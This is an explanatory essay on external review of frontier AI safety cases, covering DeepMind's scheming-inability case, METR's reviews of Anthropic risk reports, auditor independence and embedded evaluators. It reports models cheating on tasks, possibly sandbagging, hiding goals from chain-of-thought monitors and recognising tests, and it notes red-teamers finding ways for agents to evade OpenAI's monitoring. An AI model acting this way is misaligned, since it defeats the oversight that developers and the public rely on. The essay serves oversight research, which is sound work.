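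Two separate teams can also help estimate how many defeaters remain, using a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds ten defeaters and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40 percent. If its eight are also 40 percent of all the defeaters, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so about six remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. If both teams tend to find the obvious defeaters, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. A developer should therefore treat it as a minimum, and keep searching if even the minimum is too high.

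## External review of written safety cases

In an external review, people outside the developer assess its written argument. They check whether the top-level claim has a clear scope and follows from the sub-claims, whether the evidence fits the claims, and what the developer has left out. In the cyber example, the developer might have overlooked attackers who already hold a stolen password. Testers who rerun the developer's tests seldom notice an omission like that, because there is no test to rerun.

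Few external reviews of frontier AI safety cases are public. A small team with almost no inside access has reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using confidential material.

### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming while in use inside the company. The argument was only about ability, so they did not have to show that the model's goals were good.

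DeepMind first claimed that a misaligned model would need both of two abilities to cause severe harm. One is the stealth of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. DeepMind then argued from test results that the tested model lacks at least one of these abilities.

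In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the safety case did not justify deployment. Stephen Barrett also led the work on multiplying confidences in the seven-day claim, and Robin Bloomfield is one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. Six people, some working on their first safety case, each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total.

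After background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the first person to speak would not steer the others. The team then checked the scope and the logic. Two members took one branch each, listed its defeaters, and criticised each other's lists. DeepMind had said little about the system surrounding the model, so the reviewers wrote their own description, with eleven components including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the model's work. They also worked out several ways an internal model could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence, looked for counter-examples, and finally wrote three counter-cases.

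#### A claim with undefined terms

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case. In another paper, it had described such harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to state the one it is using. They set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

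The term "internal deployment" was just as vague. It could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers thought the wider meaning would require much stronger evidence, since a bad change to one of those products could reach billions of people.

The top-level claim was also broader than the argument for it. DeepMind writes about harm through scheming in the text, but claims in the diagram that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". The reviewers describe a scenario in which an engineer gives a coding assistant too many permissions, a colleague approves its plausible-looking change, and the new settings bring down Google's cloud service. The model would need neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this outage. DeepMind could answer that it never meant to cover such accidents,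 but adding "through scheming" to the claim would have prevented the objection.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. The reviewers objected that the case gave no measurable way to tell when it had expired. Meanwhile, DeepMind would be trying to improve its models' planning and awareness of their surroundings, because customers want both.

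#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The high bar for stealth depends on the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. They offered two counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to Britain alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls, though no one had hidden anything.

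Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage is a full counterexample. Both incidents were accidents, and overseers might be better at noticing a saboteur than a mistake. But a saboteur who made a change look like a routine update would face much the same controls as CrowdStrike's engineers did. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore enough to undermine the claim, and DeepMind would need another reason to set such a high bar for stealth.

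#### Tests that support a narrower claim

Two reviewers weighed each test result using the reasoning behind likelihood ratios, but gave their verdicts in words because any numbers would have been too subjective. They found that this forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, though they did not find the verdicts themselves directly useful.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave real support to the safety case. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests came down to noticing that a task was impossible without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven.

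They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. A deployed model may have memory, tools and background documents that supply part of what it failed to work out in a test. DeepMind also acknowledged as a limitation that it had no evidence to rule out sandbagging.

#### Three counter-cases

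The three counter-cases show that DeepMind had not established its conclusion. They are not meant to show that the model would cause harm, which would be a stronger claim.

The reviewers' first objection is to the use of the tests, because models may be sandbagging, the tests cover a narrow set of tasks, and behaviour alone is limited evidence about an opaque model. Their second objection is to the reliance on human oversight, because AI agents can work faster than people can check and copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The reviewers also cite DeepMind's own results, in which models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 percent of the time without detection.

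The third counter-case concerns how the developer tests and manages the model. The developer may update the model after testing it, the model may be able to tamper with the software that tests it, and managers may relax oversight to save money. Evaluation scores cannot rule out any of these, which is why aviation and nuclear regulators also look at a company's processes and management. A red team probing the model would probably not have raised this objection.

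#### How fair the review was

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, explained the intended top-level claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company, so readers cannot tell which objections it accepts.

It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide anything. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, so some of their criticism is too harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. However, a reader of the model card could easily have thought the case was more than research.

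Some of the standards are also out of reach for any frontier developer. The reviewers point out that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this by testing alone. Every current safety case for a frontier model would fail that standard, so it does not distinguish good cases from bad ones. The reviewers think DeepMind's case is more explicit than most public justifications and say its gaps reflect the state of the field. Their specific objections are more useful than their overall verdict because DeepMind could act on many of them by defining its terms and narrowing its claim.

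### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much more to work with, because Anthropic gave it confidential documents and answered its questions for each review. METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection adds real uncertainty about a claim, but only a critical one would make METR reject the report's main conclusion. METR rated none of its objections critical in the reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026.

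#### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Anthropic's first report of this kind covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It examined nine routes to such harm, including weakening safety research and poisoning the training data of later models. It also relied on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

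For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR to comment on the redactions, and METR judged them reasonable. METR had no direct way to verify some claims, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

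METR's most valuable contribution began with a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not pushed the model to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalised for writing about misbehaviour may learn to stop writing about it while still misbehaving, and monitors that read the reasoning will miss it. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, it investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem. It attributed the wrong answer to internal miscommunication that came to light only because of METR's questions.

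This was an honest mistake about a fact the safety argument depended on, and Anthropic's own staff had missed it. A reviewer with only the public report could not have found it. METR also interviewed an employee who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether they matched what staff believed. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very small sample.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it still had three significant objections to the final version:

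- Opus 4 might hide a bad goal without having to reason about it in words, especially after training that discouraged such reasoning.
- The model might recognise alignment tests more easily than Anthropic allowed, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

METR thought these mattered little for Opus 4, mainly because the model's abilities were so limited.

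#### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic again judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". METR again accepted this conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). This time METR had access to the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and had seen bad behaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task the model could complete, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. If the tests missed this behaviour, they might also have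 missed something worse.

The second main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR thought was unlikely to catch a dangerous new ability as it emerged.

METR and Anthropic settled several smaller points in private correspondence, which also raised a new one. Anthropic had published results on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden harmful task during ordinary work, but it told METR that these experiments had problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

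METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one of the revised text, and recommends the first. Publishing both lets readers see what the review changed. For example, METR objected that Anthropic had traced the risk of misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could cause it too. METR dropped this objection after the revision, along with a complaint that Anthropic had not specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

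#### May 2026: automated research

Anthropic's February risk report included a section on the risk that AI could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, by automating research. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, and AI research is the field where such a danger would show up early. Anthropic's automated tests no longer distinguished between strong models, so it based the claim about Opus 4.6 mainly on the same staff survey.

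METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the harshest of the three. METR found the section's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of science.

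METR objected that Anthropic had asserted without argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It also objected that Anthropic had treated full automation as the danger point, since progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

The remaining objections concern the survey. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Initially, however, three had thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it, and two had thought this was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR found that Anthropic had counted one of them as a no,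 although that person had never directly answered no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the published report.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five staff members it contacted hard, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey's results in one direction. Staff could also see from the survey's title that its purpose was to decide whether a danger threshold applied, and one table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

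The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could have reported the same result. A survey with that scale cannot support a claim that the risk is very low, however many people answer it. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people write in any figure.

### How well people judge what AI does for their work

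METR distrusts staff surveys partly because of its own experiments. In early 2025, it let 16 experienced software developers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed that it had cut their time by roughly a fifth.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. AI cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but the uncertainty range for each group included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those asked said they had held back tasks they did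 not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it cannot say by how much.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported gains in the value of the work were smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times (METR, 2026). The difference may arise because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two measures. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

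These findings only partly support METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey. The developers in the first experiment thought AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, they would overrate the model, which would make their answer that it could not replace a researcher more reassuring. The experiment does show that experienced people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work, even when they have just finished it. But Anthropic asked its staff for something harder, a forecast of what a new model could do after three months of improvements to its tools, and METR's studies do not show which way people err on that question. The coarse scale and the selective follow-up are therefore stronger objections than the experiment.

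METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed in future surveys, and to survey managers or productivity researchers more than the people doing the work. Managers may well see more of the results, but they may also have a greater stake in the next release.

### Risk assessments by outsiders

A review starts from the developer's text, so the developer largely decides which dangers the review covers. METR's May review did not examine the parts of the February report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later discovered the gap in its biological weapons filters. METR might have missed the gap even if it had reviewed those parts, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it, and Anthropic might have given a confident wrong answer if asked about the filters. Still, the most serious known factual error in the report was in a part that METR had not reviewed.

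METR took another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and wrote the risk assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed the danger from AI agents used inside the companies, in particular the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission or control. Because one outside body chose the question and the period, each company could not define the risk to suit itself. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

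No outside body has an automatic right to review Anthropic's reports. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of its directors, can now require an external review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) urged the Trust to require one for the next report at the latest.

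The August report would have been a good choice for external review. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests no longer registered improvements. In May, METR had found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

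In all three reviews, METR found weak reasoning but still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. A flawed argument can have a correct conclusion, as the argument about strange matter did: the corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny. But METR's agreement does not show that Anthropic's arguments were good enough, because METR says it also relied on other evidence. In March it was more confident because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and in May that kind of evidence was essential.

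Public use is much better evidence for the May conclusion than for the March one. If Opus 4.6 could do the work of a researcher, thousands of customers would have had a reason to discover and announce it, so the absence of such reports is substantial evidence that it cannot. But a model with a hidden goal might behave well for weeks, in which case a period without reported problems would be almost as likely with the goal as without it.

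Evidence of this kind also becomes available only after release. A developer deciding whether to release a much more capable model would have only its tests and its argument, and METR judged that combination insufficient for Opus 4.6. The approvals therefore only weakly support the next report that reasons the same way. They mostly reflect how limited the models were in 2025 and early 2026.

METR's reviews can find faults. METR uncovered the mistake about training pressure and the miscounted survey answer, and in May it stated that the evidence in the report would not have convinced it. However, nobody knows how many faults METR missed, because nobody has planted errors in a risk report and counted how many a reviewer finds. Readers therefore can't calculate how much a favourable review should raise their confidence.

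The reviews mainly changed the reports. Anthropic corrected facts, explained its reasoning better and disclosed more. It also gave METR encouraging signs that it would avoid putting pressure on the reasoning of future models. None of the reviews led Anthropic to change its overall conclusion. Customers were already using the models, so the reviews could not have delayed a release. Reviews this late can still warn users and improve the next report.

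### What a review costs in time

The table shows how long each review took and how many objections the reviewers withdrew because of the developer's changes.

| Review | Time taken | Objections withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues on DeepMind | Three months, part-time | None; DeepMind published no revision in response |
| METR, October 2025 | Ten weeks (20 August to 28 October) | 11 of 23, after allowing for new ones |
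| METR, March 2026 | Three weeks (11 February to 4 March) | 8, two of them significant |
| METR, May 2026 | Seven weeks (6 March to 27 April) | 2, one of them significant, in expectation of Anthropic's changes |

These are calendar times, and only the DeepMind team recorded its labour. Four person-months costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The delay is a bigger problem, because by the time METR finished its May review, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review applied to.

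The DeepMind reviewers spent much of their time on work that the developer could have done. They had to define severe harm, describe the system and list the routes to harm before they could judge the argument. They noticed many of the main problems on first reading, and they say that with closer contact with the developer they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing parts. METR's three-week review was quicker partly because Anthropic answered questions throughout and METR had reviewed a similar report a few months earlier.

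A developer could save more time by sending its safety case to reviewers in stages. The definitions, scope and logic do not depend on test results, so reviewers could examine them while the model is still in training, when there is time to run another test if they find a gap in the argument. Before release, they would need to check only the evidence.

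## What makes a verifier independent

When METR reviewed the misalignment claims in Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this and said Anthropic had done neither. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. That reflects well on Anthropic, but if it had used the veto, readers might never have learned what METR thought.

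Six things decide how independent a verifier is: who pays it, who chooses it, what it may see, whom it may talk to, what it may publish, and whether it shares the developer's assumptions and methods. Narrow access and shared assumptions make a verifier less likely to find a flaw. A verifier that needs the developer's money or goodwill may find a flaw and play it down. Limits on publishing can keep an honest finding from the people who need it. For an outside reader, the detection probability is therefore a product of three probabilities:

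*d* = P(finds the flaw) × P(reports it, if found) × P(may publish it, if reported)

If a team finds 70 percent of serious flaws, reports 90 percent of those, and can publish 80 percent of what it reports, its detection probability is about 50 percent. Complete freedom to publish would raise it to 63 percent. Even if the team reported and published everything it found, the probability would be 70 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured all three for an AI evaluator. One experiment in another field measured how reporting changes when the inspected company no longer chooses and pays its inspector.

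### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Each plant used to choose its auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and picked 233 of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

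- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with these re-checks earned more.

Audits under the old system gave the regulator almost no information about whether a plant was over the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Auditors reported that 7 percent of the plants that stayed in that system exceeded the limit, while the figure from independent measurements was 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean audit, and even if every reported violation was real, 52 of those 93 were over the limit, so a clean audit lowered the chance of a violation only from 59 to 56 percent.

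Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems during the experiment reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

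Plants were randomly assigned to the new system, so this experiment provides much stronger evidence than the accident inquiries and interviews behind most claims about safety regulation. Its main weakness is that it changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from central payment and how much from the auditors knowing that someone might repeat their readings.

### How far the trial carries over to AI

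Any competent auditor could have found the violations in Gujarat by taking a sample from a chimney, but auditors either did not take one or did not report what they found. AI evaluators more often have trouble finding the faults. Auditors who looked for faults planted in AI models and research had every reason to report them, and still missed many. Better incentives would not have helped them much, though better access did in some of those tests. The Gujarat trial is evidence about whether auditors report honestly, but a verifier also needs the skill to find faults.

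Re-checks should work well for anything a second team can measure again, such as test scores, incident counts in a log, or whether a safeguard was running. A random re-check would probably have caught the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters. Nobody can re-measure the chance that a model has a hidden goal in this way, so the nearest substitute is to plant a fault and see whether reviewers find it.

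Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors and companies, but only a handful of companies build frontier models and few organisations can evaluate them. Even so, choosing at random among three or four qualified evaluators would stop a developer from picking the one it expects to be most lenient.

The reward an auditor stands to lose is also different. In Gujarat it was next year's fee. Some AI evaluators take no fee from the developer, but they need its permission to study unreleased models, and it might not invite them back after a harsh report. METR's experience so far suggests otherwise. In October, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, only months after METR's harsh review in May. But this is one company at a time when it wanted to look open, and it may behave differently when an unwelcome report would delay a valuable model.

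The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator can close a plant, so owners had a reason to worry once the reports became accurate. Nobody outside an American AI company can yet stop a release because of an evaluator's report. Publicity may put some of the same pressure on AI companies, as when the Hugging Face breach led both OpenAI and Anthropic to promise more outside scrutiny.

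### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. They are called embedded evaluators because they work inside the developer with access to its internal systems.

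Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can instead see the material and publish their conclusions. This gives the public a better-informed judgment, but people must trust whoever makes it.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it. METR's six embedded staff have company computers, office space and internal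 tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than those for the August review. A redaction in a narrow category could still hide the decisive fact, but METR could tell readers that it objected.

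Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

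Other METR researchers cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This further limits the risk of leaking Anthropic's secrets, but it also means that colleagues cannot check the six members' work for mistakes.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, is in the lowest tier. The outside reviewer with the narrowest access and the least freedom to publish is therefore covering the subject in which Anthropic found its filter gap. Anthropic has said it will consider better terms for SecureBio after this review.

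#### Too few people, and too close

Critics of the arrangement with METR say that six people are too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. How much this matters depends on the flaw. If the team read a random fifth of the relevant records, it would have a 20 percent chance of seeing a problem that appears in only one record, and an 89 percent chance of seeing one that left traces in ten. A small team can therefore be quite good at noticing a widespread habit, such as poor monitoring, but bad at noticing a single incident that nobody has flagged. METR's staff choose what to read, so they should do better than a random sample.

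Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Such ties need not make anyone lenient, and METR's May review was not lenient. The subtler risk is that people who talk every week come to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones, since even Knight and Leveson's programmers, who never met, made the same mistakes.

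Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its examiners, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and the only penalty is damage to its reputation.

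### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise on the day Amodei made it. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessment, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outsiders to assess its safety cases, including whether its teams followed the conditions in them. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Time to fix a security hole protects both the public and the company if the delay has a limit.

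On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would start:

- Apollo Research is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. A second assessment, of the monitors, is agreed only in outline.
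- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is to judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is to analyse training runs and help find faults in them.

The table compares two of these agreements with METR's at Anthropic on the conditions other than money.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
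|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each embedded person |
| What it may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Whom it may talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
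| What it may publish | Its assessments, with redactions in fixed categories | Two reports, with redactions | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Shared methods | METR had already reviewed several Anthropic reports | Apollo and OpenAI had done joint research | Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests |
| People and time | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |

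Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce may request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the four agreements and called the choice of partners credible, but he thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The agreements may meet OpenAI's weaker commitment under the White House Accord.

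#### Approved interviewees and no internal chat

Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it can suggest candidates. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

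OpenAI can fairly reply that a single employee may be misinformed and that a public report should not rest on an informal remark. But official statements can also be wrong, as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure was.

If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore cannot warn Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

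An evaluator with access to OpenAI's messages from June could see whether anyone had disagreed with the decision to let the evaluation continue after the alert. The messages record what people believed before anyone asked them, whereas people interviewed months later would remember events as tidier than they were.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Starting small is sensible when neither side has done this before, though Anthropic offered METR much more without having standards to follow either.

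#### Models that Transluce cannot write about

Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If it found a problem in an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach, the public would not hear of it from Transluce. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disagreements about access to the committee. Unlike the public, the committee can act on a finding, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment, and nobody outside would know if it did nothing.

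Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo has won similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency". These rights let readers judge how much to trust a clean result, although they do not help an evaluator find anything. Few earlier outside assessments have given readers this information.

METR's first assessment gives it more freedom than the others in one respect, since METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments within the selected training run. The choice of run limits this freedom. OpenAI has acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October, when METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

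### Six days at OpenAI

In an earlier investigation, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its internal records. Mother Jones reports that they were first allowed two days on site and later came back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days on site, compared with the roughly four person-months that reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent on one published document.

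The records were far too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The team acknowledged in its report that these agents have significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote in August that their output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that there are no good methods yet for understanding what many AI agents are doing together.

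The investigation was meant to examine people's reliance on AI systems they could not fully check, but its use of AI agents created the same problem. An AI summary that leaves out an episode gives the reader no sign that anything is missing. If the agents were built on models like those under investigation, they might also tend to treat those models' conduct as normal.

The work was still worth doing. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the team, says it revealed the scale of the incident. The investigators already knew that something had gone wrong, and a flaw that leaves many traces is easy to confirm even with poor tools. If the team had instead been asked whether any serious incident had happened, and had found none, the same six days of work would have been much weaker evidence.

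Short visits work better when the question is narrow. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported on three weeks they spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. Earlier, in March, another METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's monitoring and also found new weaknesses. All three had deep access to one system and a clear aim, and the developers fixed or could fix the problems they found.

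### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

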